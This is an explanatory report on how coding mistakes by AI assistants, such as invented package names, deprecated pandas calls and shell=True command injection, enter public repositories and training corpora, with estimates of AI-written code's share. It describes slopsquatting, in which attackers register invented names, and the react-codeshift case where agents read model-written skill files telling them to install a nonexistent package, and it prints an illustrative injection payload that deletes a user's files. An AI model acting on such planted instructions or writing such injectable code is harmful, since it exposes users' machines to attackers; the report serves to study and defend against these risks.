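# Coding errors from AI assistants in public code and in later training data

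## How could an assistant's coding mistake reach a later model?

An AI coding assistant is a language model, or an agent built on one, that writes or changes code for a user. The model learned to program by training on text and code, and much of the code in such training data comes from public sites like GitHub. Code written by assistants now appears on the same sites. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) cites a GitHub count of more than 1.1 million public projects that used AI coding tools between 2024 and 2025. A mistake that an assistant makes today could therefore end up in the next model's training data.

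Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025), in *Cracks in The Stack*, warned that people train new models on faulty model output, which passes the faults on. Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, described a loop in which AI writes code, the code enters GitHub, GitHub code enters the next training corpus, and the next model learns from it. Neither team traced a single mistake through the whole loop. Each step is a separate event, and the loop can break at any of them.

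### How programmers share code

A repository holds a project's files and the record of changes to them. Each recorded change, called a commit, includes the changed lines, a date, an author and a short message. Some commits also have an AI marker, such as a co-author line that names an assistant. To change another person's project, a contributor usually opens a pull request, a proposal that the maintainers can test and discuss before they merge or refuse it. A fork is a copy of a whole repository under another account, and it does not receive corrections to the original unless its owner fetches them.

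Most programs also need outside packages, called dependencies, to run. Programmers install them by name from a package registry, a public catalogue such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Churilov (2026) notes in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* that anyone with an email address can publish to these two registries, and that neither reviews first-time uploads.

Static analysis tools inspect code without running it by comparing it with a list of rules. In one example from Liu and colleagues, the JavaScript checker ESLint flagged a setting that appeared twice in a file Claude had changed.

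### Three mistakes that behave differently

Here is an import of a package that does not exist:

```python
import vectorcache
```

The name vectorcache comes from *Names Can Hurt* (2026), a study of coding models that run on a user's own machine. PyPI had no package by that name when the researchers checked, which makes it a phantom package. A program that tries to import it stops at once, and trying to install it also fails.

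If somebody registers a package name that an assistant invented, the install succeeds and the registrant's code runs on the user's machine. Registering invented names for this purpose is known as slopsquatting. The user may notice little. Eriksen's *npx Confusion* describes how npm shows a "not found" error for a missing package, but only a prompt to proceed once the name is registered. Registration is uncommon, though. Churilov found that about 1% of invented names were registered within six months. Detecting invented names is not straightforward, because a Python package and the module inside it can have different names (scikit-image is imported as `skimage`). Churilov had to remove 26 entries from an earlier list of invented names for this reason.

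The next example adds a row to a table with pandas, a widely used Python library for data:

```python
df = df.append(new_row)
```

*Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 114 papers, uses this call as an example of outdated code. The pandas maintainers deprecated the call, meaning they told users to replace it. For a while it still worked but printed a warning. Pandas 2.0 removed it, so the line now fails on up-to-date installations but still runs on old ones.

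Assistants are prone to this mistake partly because each model has a knowledge cutoff, a date after which its training data contains little or nothing. Qwen2.5 Coder came out in September 2024 with a cutoff of February 2024, seven months earlier, according to *Teaching LLMs a Low-Resource Language* (2026). Even when a change predates the cutoff, the training data can contain years of the old usage and only a few months of the new.

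The last example checks whether another computer responds:

```python
subprocess.run("ping -c 1 " + host, shell=True)
```

With `shell=True`, Python passes the whole text to the shell, the program that interprets typed commands. If `host` is `example.com`, the shell only runs the ping. But if a stranger can set `host` to `example.com; rm -rf ~`, the shell runs the ping and then deletes the user's files. Passing the command as a list of separate arguments, without a shell, prevents this attack, which is called command injection. Ordinary tests don't reveal the flaw, because the line works as intended with ordinary input.

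### From the prompt to the corpus

Liu and colleagues found a real case of this kind in hysteria2, a repository with about 1,700 stars (bookmarks that GitHub users give to projects they like). A commit by GitHub Copilot added a `shell=True` call that stopped a system service. The command was fixed text, so an outsider could not inject anything into it, but a later edit could have made it vulnerable by adding user input. A later commit, made with Copilot's help, removed `shell=True`, with security as the stated reason. A crawler that visited between the two commits would have copied the version with `shell=True`.

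The mistake would not be passed on if the first model wrote the safe form. Training data is only one influence on whether a model does this, and He et al. list others: the model's architecture, its later tuning, the prompt and the method of picking each word. An assistant can also look up package names or run a checker before it answers.

Next, the user has to accept the code. Running it exposes a missing package and may show a deprecation warning, but only a reader who knows the risk will object to the shell call. Agents also ask permission to act, which gives the user another decision to make. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use agents, though not a representative sample. Even among respondents who said they carefully checked all or nearly all of an agent's code, 61% often approved some kind of action without a close look.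 This matters for phantom packages because a malicious package can do its damage during installation, before anyone reviews the code.

In a well-run project, the change then goes through a pull request, with tests, static analysis and a human reviewer. Security checkers can flag `shell=True` if the maintainers have switched on the relevant rules. But many pull requests get no human review. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. They found no recorded review for 61%, and a person took part in reviewing only about one in six. AI authorship alone doesn't explain the missing reviews. In projects where the team could compare the two, 35% of human-written requests had no review, compared with 29% of the agents' requests. Among requests that were reviewed, people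 working without AI handled 25% of the human-written ones but only 8% of the agents'.

Any rule or reviewer that decides which code gets in is a gate, and Song and colleagues give a formula for its effect. Let p(c|x) be the probability that a model writes code c for task x, and r(x,c) the probability that the gate accepts it. The accepted code then has the distribution

q(c|x) = p(c|x) · r(x,c) / Z(x),

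where Z(x) rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. So a gate reduces a mistake's share only if it accepts faulty code less often than sound code. Say that one script in ten contains the shell call. A reviewer who refuses half of those and none of the others brings the share down to about 5%. A test suite that checks only whether scripts work leaves it at 10%, however many other bugs it catches. An AI reviewer close to the model that wrote the code is a doubtful gate for the same reason, since it may find the model's habits normal.

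The mistake can also reach a later model if someone posts the snippet as an answer on a programming site. Readers there can vote an answer down or correct it, but corpus builders collect those sites too. The Pile, an early open corpus, took material from both GitHub and the Stack Exchange network, according to the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025).

Once the code is public, other people may copy it before the mistake is fixed, and a fix in the original leaves their copies unchanged. Even a bug that crashes the program can remain for weeks. Liu and colleagues describe an undefined constant, introduced by Copilot in Intel's librealsense, that stayed for more than three weeks. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025), a study of commits from the top 1,000 GitHub repositories and of code changes linked to known vulnerabilities, reports near-identical insecure templates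 in unrelated projects. Its researchers suspect that the templates came from shared models, though they had to rely on a detector to decide which code was AI-written.

### What crawlers and corpus builders keep

Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, published the largest open corpus of source code, *The Stack v3*, in 2026. Its crawler collected 224 million repositories and finished on 7 August 2025. Hugging Face skipped forks with fewer than five stars and copied each repository's main branch as it stood when the crawler visited, without history, so the corpus leaves out mistakes fixed before the visit but includes those fixed afterwards. It also excludes code that is in a private repository, has too restrictive a licence, or is removed at its owner's request. Plenty of assistant-written code will have avoided all these exclusions. *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, a news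 item on the release, concludes that future models will learn partly from the output of current ones.

Before training, Hugging Face filters the crawl. It drops files with too few letters, very long lines, large blocks of encoded data or a notice that a tool generated them, and it replaces passwords and personal details with placeholders. None of the published filters checks whether a program runs, whether its calls are current or whether it contains a known insecure pattern. A short working script with `shell=True` would pass, and a file that imports a nonexistent package would too, even though almost any attempt to run it would have exposed the error. From each group of near-identical files, the company keeps the one whose repository has the most stars, which may not be the corrected one.

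*daVinci-LLM* (2026) used a different filter, requiring repositories to have at least ten stars and then removing low-quality files with a small model. Hysteria2 would easily have met the star requirement. The training data also included code that models had generated specifically for training, and mistakes in such code could reach a later model without ever being on GitHub.

Bugs that someone has already fixed can also end up in training data. Jahanshahi and Mockus found that 17% of file versions in The Stack v2 had a newer version somewhere in public code, and that 17% of those updates were bug fixes, which is roughly 3% of the corpus. The figure is approximate because they identified fixes by keywords in commit messages. The snapshot dates from 2023, so people rather than AI assistants presumably wrote most of these bugs.

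The problem is worse in corpora that include a project's whole history. Chopra (2026), in *Git History Is a Pangenome*, ran a standard deduplication script over every version of every file in 306 randomly chosen repositories and a smaller group of mature ones. The script keeps one version from each group of near-copies and ignores dates. It kept the current version for only 40–52% of files. Sorting the versions newest first raised that to 94% with almost no extra work.

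A model doesn't necessarily learn every error in its training corpus. Training adjusts the model to make each next fragment of text more probable given the text before it. One `shell=True` among the 4.9 trillion fragments of The Stack v3's training set will hardly change the model. Thousands of similar lines might, unless safe versions outnumber them or later tuning steers the model away from them. He and colleagues found 14 papers that connect defective or obsolete training code with incorrect output, and ten that connect vulnerable training code with insecure output. Some of these effects are small. In one comparison, removing syntax errors from the training code lowered the share of invalid programs in the output from 7.13% to 6.68%.

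### A shorter route, without training

A faulty file can mislead an agent that reads it during a task. In January 2026 Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, registered an npm package called react-codeshift. No package by that name had ever existed. Aikido traced the name to a single commit of 47 model-written "skills", text files that tell an agent how to do a task. A model had apparently blended the names of two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod. The name had spread to 237 repositories through forks and copies, including a Japanese translation. Eriksen reports in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* that the empty package began to receive downloads and that some agents were trying to install it. Agents could get the name from the files without having learned it in training, so a cleaner training corpus would not have helped. Someone had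 to correct the files or check the name before installing the package.

### Three questions that need separate evidence

Researchers can directly test whether models make a coding mistake by giving them the same tasks and checking the results. Churilov checked 199,840 responses from five recent models and found that 3.6–5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist. This kind of test cannot show whether anyone kept the code.

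Researchers have to search real repositories to learn whether an assistant's mistake persists in public code. Liu and colleagues ran static analysis on files before and after each commit with an AI marker, then looked for the same faults in the project's latest version. Their method misses AI-written code that carries no marker, and finding a fault on GitHub does not show that any training corpus includes it.

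Showing that a later model inherited the mistake is by far the hardest step. Two models may both write `df.append` because they learned it from the same old human-written code, with no influence from the first model's output. The cleanest experiment would train two models on data that differs only in whether it contains the faulty code. He and colleagues found few studies that isolate one property of the data in this way, and most commercial developers do not disclose enough about their training data for outsiders to trace an output to its source.

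An invented package name seems to be better evidence than a deprecated call that a mistake passed from one model to another, since people had little reason to write the name before a model did. But Churilov found 104 names that all five models invented, and those models came from four companies. If a new model produces the same invented name as an old one, it may have learned the name from code on GitHub or invented it independently.

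## How much public code is written by AI, and how can anyone tell?

A line of Python doesn't show whether a person or a model wrote it, so researchers estimate the AI share of public code in two indirect ways. Some count AI markers, which gives a minimum, because much AI-written code has no marker. Others train a classifier, a program that learns to tell AI-written code from human-written code by its style, and run it over public repositories. A classifier can also detect unmarked AI-written code, but its estimate may be too high or too low. Results from the two methods range from under 1% to 29%, mostly because the researchers counted different things, in different places and at different times.

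### What markers record

Coding agents such as Claude Code and GitHub Copilot's agent often commit their own work, and many are credited in the commit. Usually the human user is the main author, and a line at the end of the commit message names the agent, for example `Co-authored-by: copilot-swe-agent`. Less often, the agent is listed as the author, under a standard name and email address. Some agents also open pull requests from their own accounts. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (*Agentic Much?*, 2026) searched for traces of more than 50 agents, including files such as `CLAUDE.md` and `AGENTS.md`, in which developers write standing instructions for an agent.

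A marker is fairly good evidence that a tool took part, but a careless search can miscount. Some projects use an "Assisted-By" line to thank people, so a script that counts every such line will count Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, as an AI tool. Renamed repositories can also cause errors. The npm registry's address for one nine-year-old package now leads to a large, unrelated blockchain project, whose 273 marked commits could be wrongly attributed to the package.

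The much bigger problem is AI-written code that carries no marker. Users can turn off the signature in Claude Code's settings, and some other agents may not add one at all. Code completion, in which a model suggests the next few lines as the programmer types, leaves no sign in the repository that AI was used, and neither does copying code from a chat window.

In *Who's Writing Open Source Code?*, the software industry analyst firm RedMonk examined about 24,000 commits from the first half of 2026 in 15 widely used infrastructure projects. It looked for commits that named an AI co-author or an autonomous agent as author, and found dozens, less than 1% of the total. Two projects accounted for 73% of them, and almost half of the projects had none. RedMonk says the true figure can only be higher. When choosing projects, it also preferred those written in C, an older language common in system software.

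A wider count gives a higher minimum for AI's share of commits. It covers the 5,682 GitHub repositories behind the most-depended-on packages in sixteen registries. In the year to 29 July 2026, 17,279 of their 589,798 non-merge commits (2.93%) had an AI marker. The monthly rate rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026.

The two counts differ mainly because they cover different projects. The wider count also looked for two more kinds of marker than RedMonk did, but this added only about half a percentage point, while the change of projects added about three. With RedMonk's two kinds of marker alone, the rate for the first half of 2026 was 0.54% in RedMonk's projects and 3.57% in the critical packages. With all four kinds, the rates were 1.05% and 4.13%.

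Marked commits are also unevenly spread. Only 687 of the 3,533 critical repositories with any activity had a marked commit during the year, and ten repositories accounted for 41% of all marked commits. One company's decision to deploy an agent can change the rate for a whole programming community. Packages for NuGet, the registry for Microsoft's .NET platform, had one of the highest rates, 6.84%, but this falls to 0.88% without the repositories of Microsoft and its related organisations.

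Most of the jump in early 2026 came from Claude Code. Commits with its co-author line rose from 97 in December to 2,037 in March, while those with a Copilot co-author line went from one to two. Anthropic released two new models in February, so many more people may have started using Claude Code. But the rise could also mean that more users kept the tool's default signature. A marker count cannot distinguish between these explanations, as RedMonk notes about its own data.

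### Projects that use agents

Robbes and colleagues estimated that 22.20–28.66% of projects in a sample of 128,018 on GitHub showed some trace of a coding agent on 21 February 2026. The same team had estimated 15–19% for mid-October 2025 in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), and by the end of May 2026 the estimate had reached 31.63–38.23%.

The upper figure in each range allows for hidden use, and the method is simple enough to follow in numbers. A rerun in April 2026 covered 127,670 projects. Of these, 18,768 had agent files, or a rule telling Git to ignore such files, so somebody had presumably set up an agent there. Yet only 64.66% of those projects had a marked commit. Among the other 108,902 projects, 15,015 had marked commits but no agent files. Adding the two groups gives the lower estimate:

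(18,768 + 15,015) / 127,670 = 26.46%

For the upper one, the team assumed that agent users without agent files sign their commits as often as those with them. The 15,015 visible projects would then stand for 15,015 / 0.6466, or about 23,222:

(18,768 + 23,222) / 127,670 = 32.89%

People who leave no agent files may also be less inclined to leave signatures, in which case even the upper estimate is too low.

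These percentages are shares of projects, not of code, so a project with one marked commit among thousands counts the same as one that an agent wrote from start to finish. The team's follow-up, *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026), examined 12,794 projects created after 29 August 2025 and estimated that 71.83–76.15% used agents. Marked commits made up more than a fifth of all commits in 41% of the new projects, compared with 21% of the older ones. The sample included only projects with at least 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code. Few projects reach that size in a few months, and the team acknowledges that those built with agents may be more likely to.

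The follow-up also contains indirect evidence of unsigned agent work. Commits without a marker added a median of 10 lines in the older projects but 29 in the new ones. Robbes and colleagues find it implausible that people suddenly write so much more per commit, and suspect that agents wrote many of these "human" commits. They may well be right, but new projects also grow by whole files at a time, while people working on old ones mostly make small repairs. Comparing the new projects with projects that were equally young before agents arrived would help separate the two explanations.

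### Estimating the share from style

Daniotti and three colleagues published the best-known classifier estimate in *Science* in January 2026. They collected over 30 million commits that 160,097 developers made to Python projects from 2019 through 2024. The sample included 100,097 developers in the United States, plus 2,000 a year from each of China, France, Germany, India and Russia. From these commits they took 5 million functions, which are named blocks of code that each do one job, and estimated what proportion AI had written.

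The preprint *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier trained on functions whose origin was certain. The team took human-written functions from 2018, before capable code-writing models existed, and added newer ones from two collections of test problems because programming style changes over the years. The preprint puts the human set at 4,000 functions. To get matching AI code, the team had one language model describe each function in English and a second model write a new function from the description. Each pair did roughly the same job, so that the classifier would learn differences in style rather than subject. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini.

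The classifier scored an AUC of 0.96 on functions held back from training. This means that, given one AI-written and one human-written function at random, it would rate the AI-written one as more likely to be AI-written about 96 times in 100. It still works on code from newer models and from real chatbot conversations, but somewhat less accurately. Retraining it on the newer models' code improves the results.

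A classifier with an AUC of 0.96 still makes mistakes, and adding up its verdicts would give the wrong total. The team therefore corrected for them. Let d be the share of functions that the classifier flags as AI-written, t the share of truly AI-written functions that it flags, and f the share of human-written functions that it flags by mistake. The estimated AI share y is then

y = (d − f) / (t − f).

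As an invented example, suppose the classifier correctly flags 90% of AI-written functions and wrongly flags 8% of human-written ones. If it flags 31.8% of all functions, the corrected estimate of the AI-written share is (0.318 − 0.08) / (0.90 − 0.08), or 29%. But both rates come from the training examples and may differ in real repositories. If the classifier wrongly flagged 12% of human-written functions there, the true share would be about 25%.

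With the correction, Daniotti and colleagues estimated that AI wrote 29% of the Python functions that US developers created or substantially changed at the end of 2024. The estimates were 23–24% for Germany and France, 20% for India, and lower for Russia and China. In the United States, newcomers to GitHub used AI for 37% of their code and the most experienced developers for 27%.

The 29% estimate is worth taking seriously because the classifier judged each function by its code, not its date, and still produced a plausible timeline. Its US estimate is close to zero for 2020, as it should be, and rises sharply after the releases of Copilot, ChatGPT and GPT-4. Some errors could still grow over time. People who read a lot of AI-written code may start to write like it, which would push the estimate up. Developers who rework a model's output until it looks like their own would push it down. The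 study covers only Python in public projects, and nothing after 2024.

### Why the figures differ tenfold

| Estimate | What was counted | Where | When | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniotti and colleagues | New or heavily changed functions, by classifier | Python projects, US developers | End of 2024 | 29% |
| RedMonk | Commits with a marker | 15 infrastructure projects | First half of 2026 | Under 1% |
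| Critical packages | Commits with a marker | 5,682 repositories | Year to July 2026 | 2.93% |
| Critical packages | Commits with a marker | The same repositories | July 2026 | 5.32% |
| Robbes and colleagues | Projects with any agent trace | 128,018 projects | February 2026 | 22–29% |
| Robbes and colleagues | Projects with any agent trace | 12,794 new projects | April 2026 | 72–76% |

The 29% figure for functions is about ten times the 2.93% figure for commits. The dates don't explain the gap, since the higher figure is older. In August 2025, eight months after the period that the 29% describes, only 0.48% of commits to the critical packages had a marker, about a sixtieth of the figure for functions.

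Undeclared use probably explains most of the gap. In 2024 developers mainly used AI through completion and chat, which leave no markers, and coding agents only became a distinct category of tools in the first half of 2025. A marker count would have missed almost all of the AI-written functions that the classifier detected.

Counting commits can also understate AI's share of the code, because each commit counts once regardless of size, and commits with AI help tend to be larger. In the older projects that Robbes and colleagues studied, the median marked commit added 30 lines and the median unmarked one added 10. If the averages had the same ratio, 5% of commits would contain about 14% of the added lines. The classifier study may instead overstate AI's share, because it kept only functions in which a commit had changed more than 80% of the lines. That excludes small repairs to existing code,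 where assistants may have done less.

The two methods were also applied to different populations. Daniotti and colleagues included any public Python project that the developers they studied contributed to, whether or not anyone else used it. The critical packages are programs that thousands of others depend on, and their maintainers are presumably choosier about what they accept. Comparing only Python code does not close the gap, since the critical packages on PyPI had a marker rate of only 2.57%. Nobody has run both methods on the same commits, so the exact contribution of each difference is unknown.

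The broader population is more relevant to what future models will learn from, because a crawler takes in millions of ordinary projects along with the critical ones. The AI share of newly written public code is therefore likely to be much closer to the classifier's figure than to the marker counts. By late 2026 it is probably well above 29%, but this is an inference from the growth of agents, since no published classifier study covers 2026.

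### Pull requests in 2026

The newest platform-wide figure comes from GitHub. The share of pull requests that began with an AI agent's draft rose from 17% in March 2026 to more than 40% in September, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). GitHub counted 110 million such pull requests in September, about six times as many as in March.

That is a share of proposals, some of which maintainers refuse, and people may rewrite an agent's draft before it is accepted. If the total includes private repositories, crawlers also can't reach part of it. Even so, the figure contrasts sharply with the critical packages, where commits that named an autonomous agent as author made up just 0.41% of the total in July, about the same as a year earlier. Nearly all the growth in markers there came from commits in which a human author declared an AI tool's help.

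The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, surveyed 234 contributors and maintainers and announced the results on 20 October 2026 in *New LF Research Survey Shows Generative AI Cuts Open Source Coding Time*. The software company Red Hat sponsored the survey. Respondents estimated that 25% of incoming pull requests were low-quality "AI slop". The estimate was 31% in projects with more than 50 contributors.

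Only 111 people gave an estimate, as Rudra (2026) notes in *Red Hat Funded a Report*, and they did not have to base it on a count. The foundation recruited through its own newsletters and social media and through partners such as Red Hat, so people with strong views on AI may have been more likely to answer. Sources also describe the 25% differently. Carter, the foundation's head of research, calls it "low-quality, AI-generated submissions" in *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era*. A news report on the survey by Zorz (2026), *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, has "low quality or AI-generated", which would also include good AI-written code and bad human code. On Carter's wording, the 25% excludes every AI-written pull request that a maintainer thought was good, so it does not estimate AI's share of all pull requests, let alone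 of the code that projects accept.

Of the 119 survey respondents who answered about rules for AI use, 35% said their project had a formal policy permitting it, and 10% said theirs banned AI contributions. Another 23% were planning a policy, and 32% had no policy and no plans for one. About a quarter of projects had no way to verify AI-assisted contributions. Zorz reports that projects with policies mostly ask contributors to disclose AI use and take responsibility for checking their own work.

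In the same survey, about one contributor in five admitted to never disclosing their use of AI. Disclosure was much rarer in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026), which searched 10,000 popular and mature GitHub repositories for pull requests whose title or label contained "slop" or a similar term. Removing false matches by hand left 1,786 requests. Contributors had disclosed using AI in only 14% of these, in some cases only after a maintainer asked.

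Neither figure can be applied to public code as a whole. People who answer a Linux Foundation survey are probably more conscientious than average, while people whose work a maintainer labels as slop are probably less conscientious. The maintainers may also have been wrong about some of the requests, since their stated reasons ranged from failed builds to little more than a feeling that the code looked AI-written. Two repositories supplied 42% of the sample. Still, the sample shows that counting markers would reveal little about the contributions that worry maintainers most.

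It also shows how rarely maintainers record the problem. Flagged requests rose from 13 in September 2025 to 335 in July 2026, but they came from only 76 of the 10,000 repositories. If the survey's 25% is roughly right, most maintainers must be closing such requests without labeling them. Projects rarely merged the flagged requests and typically closed them within three days. The rejected code may stay public in the contributor's fork, though crawlers may not collect it.

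### What a corpus builder can know

Age is the most reliable clue to whether a person wrote a piece of code. Code that was already public in 2018 is almost certainly human-written, which is why Daniotti and colleagues used it to train their classifier. Commit dates need checking, because Git lets users set them to any date. Old code can also look new, because if someone copies a file from 2018 into a new repository today, its history there starts today. An archived copy from the time is better proof of the code's age than the commit date.

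For recent code, a corpus builder who keeps the commit history can find the marked commits. A marker usually names the tool and sometimes the model, but it doesn't show how much of the change the tool wrote or whether a person corrected it afterwards. A file that an agent created in March may also contain dozens of human edits by December, so the builder would have to trace each line to the commit that last changed it. Nobody can do this with a corpus that holds only the current files, such as The Stack v3, because co-author lines are part of the commit history.

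Agent instruction files survive in a copy of the current files and can reveal projects where the markers are incomplete. Among the critical repositories, 353 had such files, and 125 of those had no marked commit in the preceding year. Some of these teams may have set up an agent and hardly used it, while others may have used it constantly with the signature turned off. An instruction file does not show who or what wrote any particular piece of code.

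A recent file with no marker could therefore have been written by a person, a model or both. A classifier can help estimate the total amount of AI-written code if the builder retrains it on current models and checks it against code of known origin. It is much less useful for sorting individual files. With the invented error rates from above, if 29% of the code were AI-written, people would have written 18% of the functions the classifier flagged. If only 3% were AI-written, people would have written about three quarters of them. A builder could correct for this when estimating the AI share of the whole crawl, but would still not know which flagged functions people had written.

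## Do invented package names spread through public repositories?

A few percent of the packages that AI models mention do not exist. One invented name, react-codeshift, spread to more than 200 GitHub repositories, all of which got it from the same source. Nobody appears to have counted invented names across public code as a whole, so there is much less evidence on how far they spread than on how often models produce them.

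### How often models invent names

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) ran the first large test of how often models invent package names. Their paper, *We Have a Package for You!*, was published at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They had 16 models write 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript, then checked the packages named against lists of everything on PyPI and npm. Nonexistent packages made up at least 5.2% of those named by commercial models and 21.7% of those named by open models. Rates for individual models ranged from 3.59% for GPT-4 Turbo to more than a third for two versions of CodeLlama, according to Socket, a software security company. Altogether, the models invented 205,474 different names.

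Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) report in *Package Hallucinations* that when they repeated a prompt ten more times, about 45% of these names reappeared every time and about 60% at least once. Slopsquatting relies on this repetition, because registering an invented name works only if a model suggests it again to someone else.

In April 2026, Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models. The paper's fourth version, from November 2026, replaces all the earlier figures. Its overall rate of 3.6–5.0% breaks down as follows.

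| Model | Python packages invented | JavaScript packages invented | Both languages | Answers with an invented name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.38% | 2.04% | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.13% | 1.67% | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.64% | 2.74% | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.51% | 2.93% | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.95% | 2.67% | 5.02% | 2.15% |

The best of these models invents about the same share of the packages it mentions as the best model of 2024 did. The best open models have improved much more, and DeepSeek V3.2 is now about as reliable as its commercial rivals. GPT-5.4-mini has the highest share of invented packages but the lowest share of answers containing one, because it refused or returned no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts. Every model now does worse in Python than in JavaScript, whereas Spracklen and colleagues found the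 opposite.

The comparison with 2024 probably makes the newer models look better than they are. Spracklen and colleagues also asked each model which packages its code needed and which others might help, and counted the answers, while Churilov counted only install commands and imports. Models seem to invent more when asked directly for suggestions. Li and Gao (2025), in *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain*, tested four GPT and Llama models and got more nonexistent components when they asked outright for recommendations. The prompts used in the comparison have also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have been trained on them.

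The rate also depends on the task. Invented names made up about 5% of package mentions when a language model had written the prompts from package descriptions, compared with 2–3% when the prompts were real questions from Stack Overflow. Small models run locally tend to do worse than large ones, according to *Names Can Hurt*. Agents may do better, because they can look packages up or run their code, and correct an invented name before anyone else sees it. Churilov did not test agents.

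### Telling an invented name from a real one

About a fifth of the mentions that Churilov first counted as invented packages either were not invented or could not be confirmed. The earlier versions relied on package lists from 2025, so a package that appeared after the list but before the test was counted as invented. They also treated the module name in an import line as a package name.

For the new version, Churilov looked up each remaining name in the live registries through two separate interfaces, in two rounds on 7 and 8 November 2026. A name counted as absent only if every reply was "not found". Because some packages had appeared since the models wrote their answers in April, Churilov compared each package's creation date with the time of the answer. A package older than the answer meant the model had been right, while a newer one meant somebody had registered an invented name.

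Churilov excluded module names that appeared only in imports but kept any that a model had also told the user to install. Importing `google.protobuf`, the module name of Google's Protocol Buffers library, is correct, but using the module name in an install command is a mistake because the command fetches whatever is registered under that name. Excluding the import-only names removed 189 of the original 1,394 "invented" mentions for Claude Haiku 4.5, and all the corrections together reduced the total to 1,098.

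The same corrections explain why the list of names that all five models invent shrank from 127 to 104. The original count of 127 was wrong, because the stored data contained 139 names. Of these, 26 were module names from correct imports, five belonged to packages that already existed, one was an extraction error, and three remained unresolved, which leaves 104.

Other studies have had a similar problem with Python modules such as `json`, which come with the language and appear in no registry. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* that counting these modules as invented can inflate the measured rate of invented Python packages by up to 9.4 percentage points. Churilov's data contained no such cases, but an error this large makes older figures for small models doubtful.

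The 104 shared names make up less than 5% of the 2,282 distinct names that the five models invented, but they account for 42% of all invented mentions. Just over half of them differ from a real package's name by a single character. On average, two models share about 22% of the invented names that either produces. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini share the most, with 344 of 1,005.

Churilov suggests that the models may have been trained on the same tutorials, which often call a package by its module name or an informal name. The models may also apply the same naming conventions too widely. Neither explanation requires one model to have learned from another's output.

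An attacker can't use every name on the list. Four of the npm names begin with `@ember/`, a prefix that only the Ember organisation can publish under. PyPI blocks some names and treats certain different spellings as the same name. When Churilov disclosed the earlier list in April 2026, PyPI's security team said outsiders could register 41 of the names on it, and Socket put the number of available npm names at 12. Together, these made up fewer than half of the list.

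### One name in 237 repositories

The name react-codeshift first appeared on GitHub on 17 October 2025, when a single commit to the repository wshobson/agents added the 47 model-written skill files that Eriksen later identified as the source. At least two of the files contained instructions for agents to run react-codeshift through npx, which downloads an npm package if necessary and then runs it. The package was supposed to update old React code automatically, as the two real packages its name came from can do. The commands included file paths inside the imaginary package, laid out as they would be in a real one.

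When Eriksen registered the name on 14 January 2026, 237 repositories contained it. About 100 of these were forks that still had the file in its original place. One user had copied the file into more than 30 of their own repositories, and a few people had rearranged the folders. Someone had replaced npx with bunx, a similar tool that would have fetched the same missing package.

The figure of 237 reflects the popularity of the original repository more than the appeal of the name. As far as anyone knows, a model invented react-codeshift once, and people spread it by copying a whole collection of files. Most of these people may never have opened the two files that contained the error. Eriksen found no major or highly starred project among the copies. A training corpus built by the rules of The Stack v3 would exclude most of these repositories because they are forks or near-copies with few stars.

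The evidence that agents used the name is even weaker. Eriksen's empty package had about 74 downloads on its first day, which is normal for a new npm package because security scanners and mirror sites fetch everything. Over the next five days it had 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 downloads. Eriksen attributes these to agents following the skill files, since downloads of an unused package normally stop after the first day. That is plausible, but there were only 12 of these later downloads, and the count does not show who or what made them. Eriksen's employer, Aikido, also sells protection against malicious packages, so it has an interest in the threat looking serious. The article does, however, state that nobody was harmed.

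People were spreading nonexistent package names well before this, and on a larger scale. Eriksen also searched the documentation and scripts of npm packages for npx commands that pointed to unregistered names, and registered 128 of them. These were downloaded 121,539 times in seven months, and three names accounted for 79% of the downloads. One was `openapi-generator-cli`, a shortened form of the real package name `@openapitools/openapi-generator-cli`. It appeared in 650 GitHub search results, far more than react-codeshift. Eriksen does not blame AI for these errors, and a person could easily leave off a prefix.

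Human mistakes of this kind make AI-invented names harder to identify. A nonexistent package's name in a repository may have come from a person, and a model that produces the same name may be repeating it from somebody's documentation. Even tracing the name to its first appearance might not show whether a person or a model came up with it.

In an earlier case, according to DZone's *Slopsquatting supply chain attack*, a researcher named Lanyado registered a Python package name that models had invented, and the empty package received over 30,000 downloads within three months. Alibaba had put the wrong install command in the README, or introductory page, of one of its public repositories. The origin of the error is again unclear, because Alibaba's staff may have copied the command from a model's answer or made the same mistake themselves. The article is a secondary source and not fully reliable.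 It says react-codeshift spread to the 237 repositories after Eriksen registered the name, but the name was already in them.

In both cases the name spread in written instructions, probably because errors there are noticed later than errors in code. A program that imports a nonexistent package fails as soon as someone runs it, and its author will usually fix the line before sharing the code. But a command in a README or a skill file can go unused for months, and a project's tests rarely run it. Phantom packages are therefore probably rarer in committed code than in models' answers, so the 3.6–5.0% rate is not a reliable estimate for GitHub.

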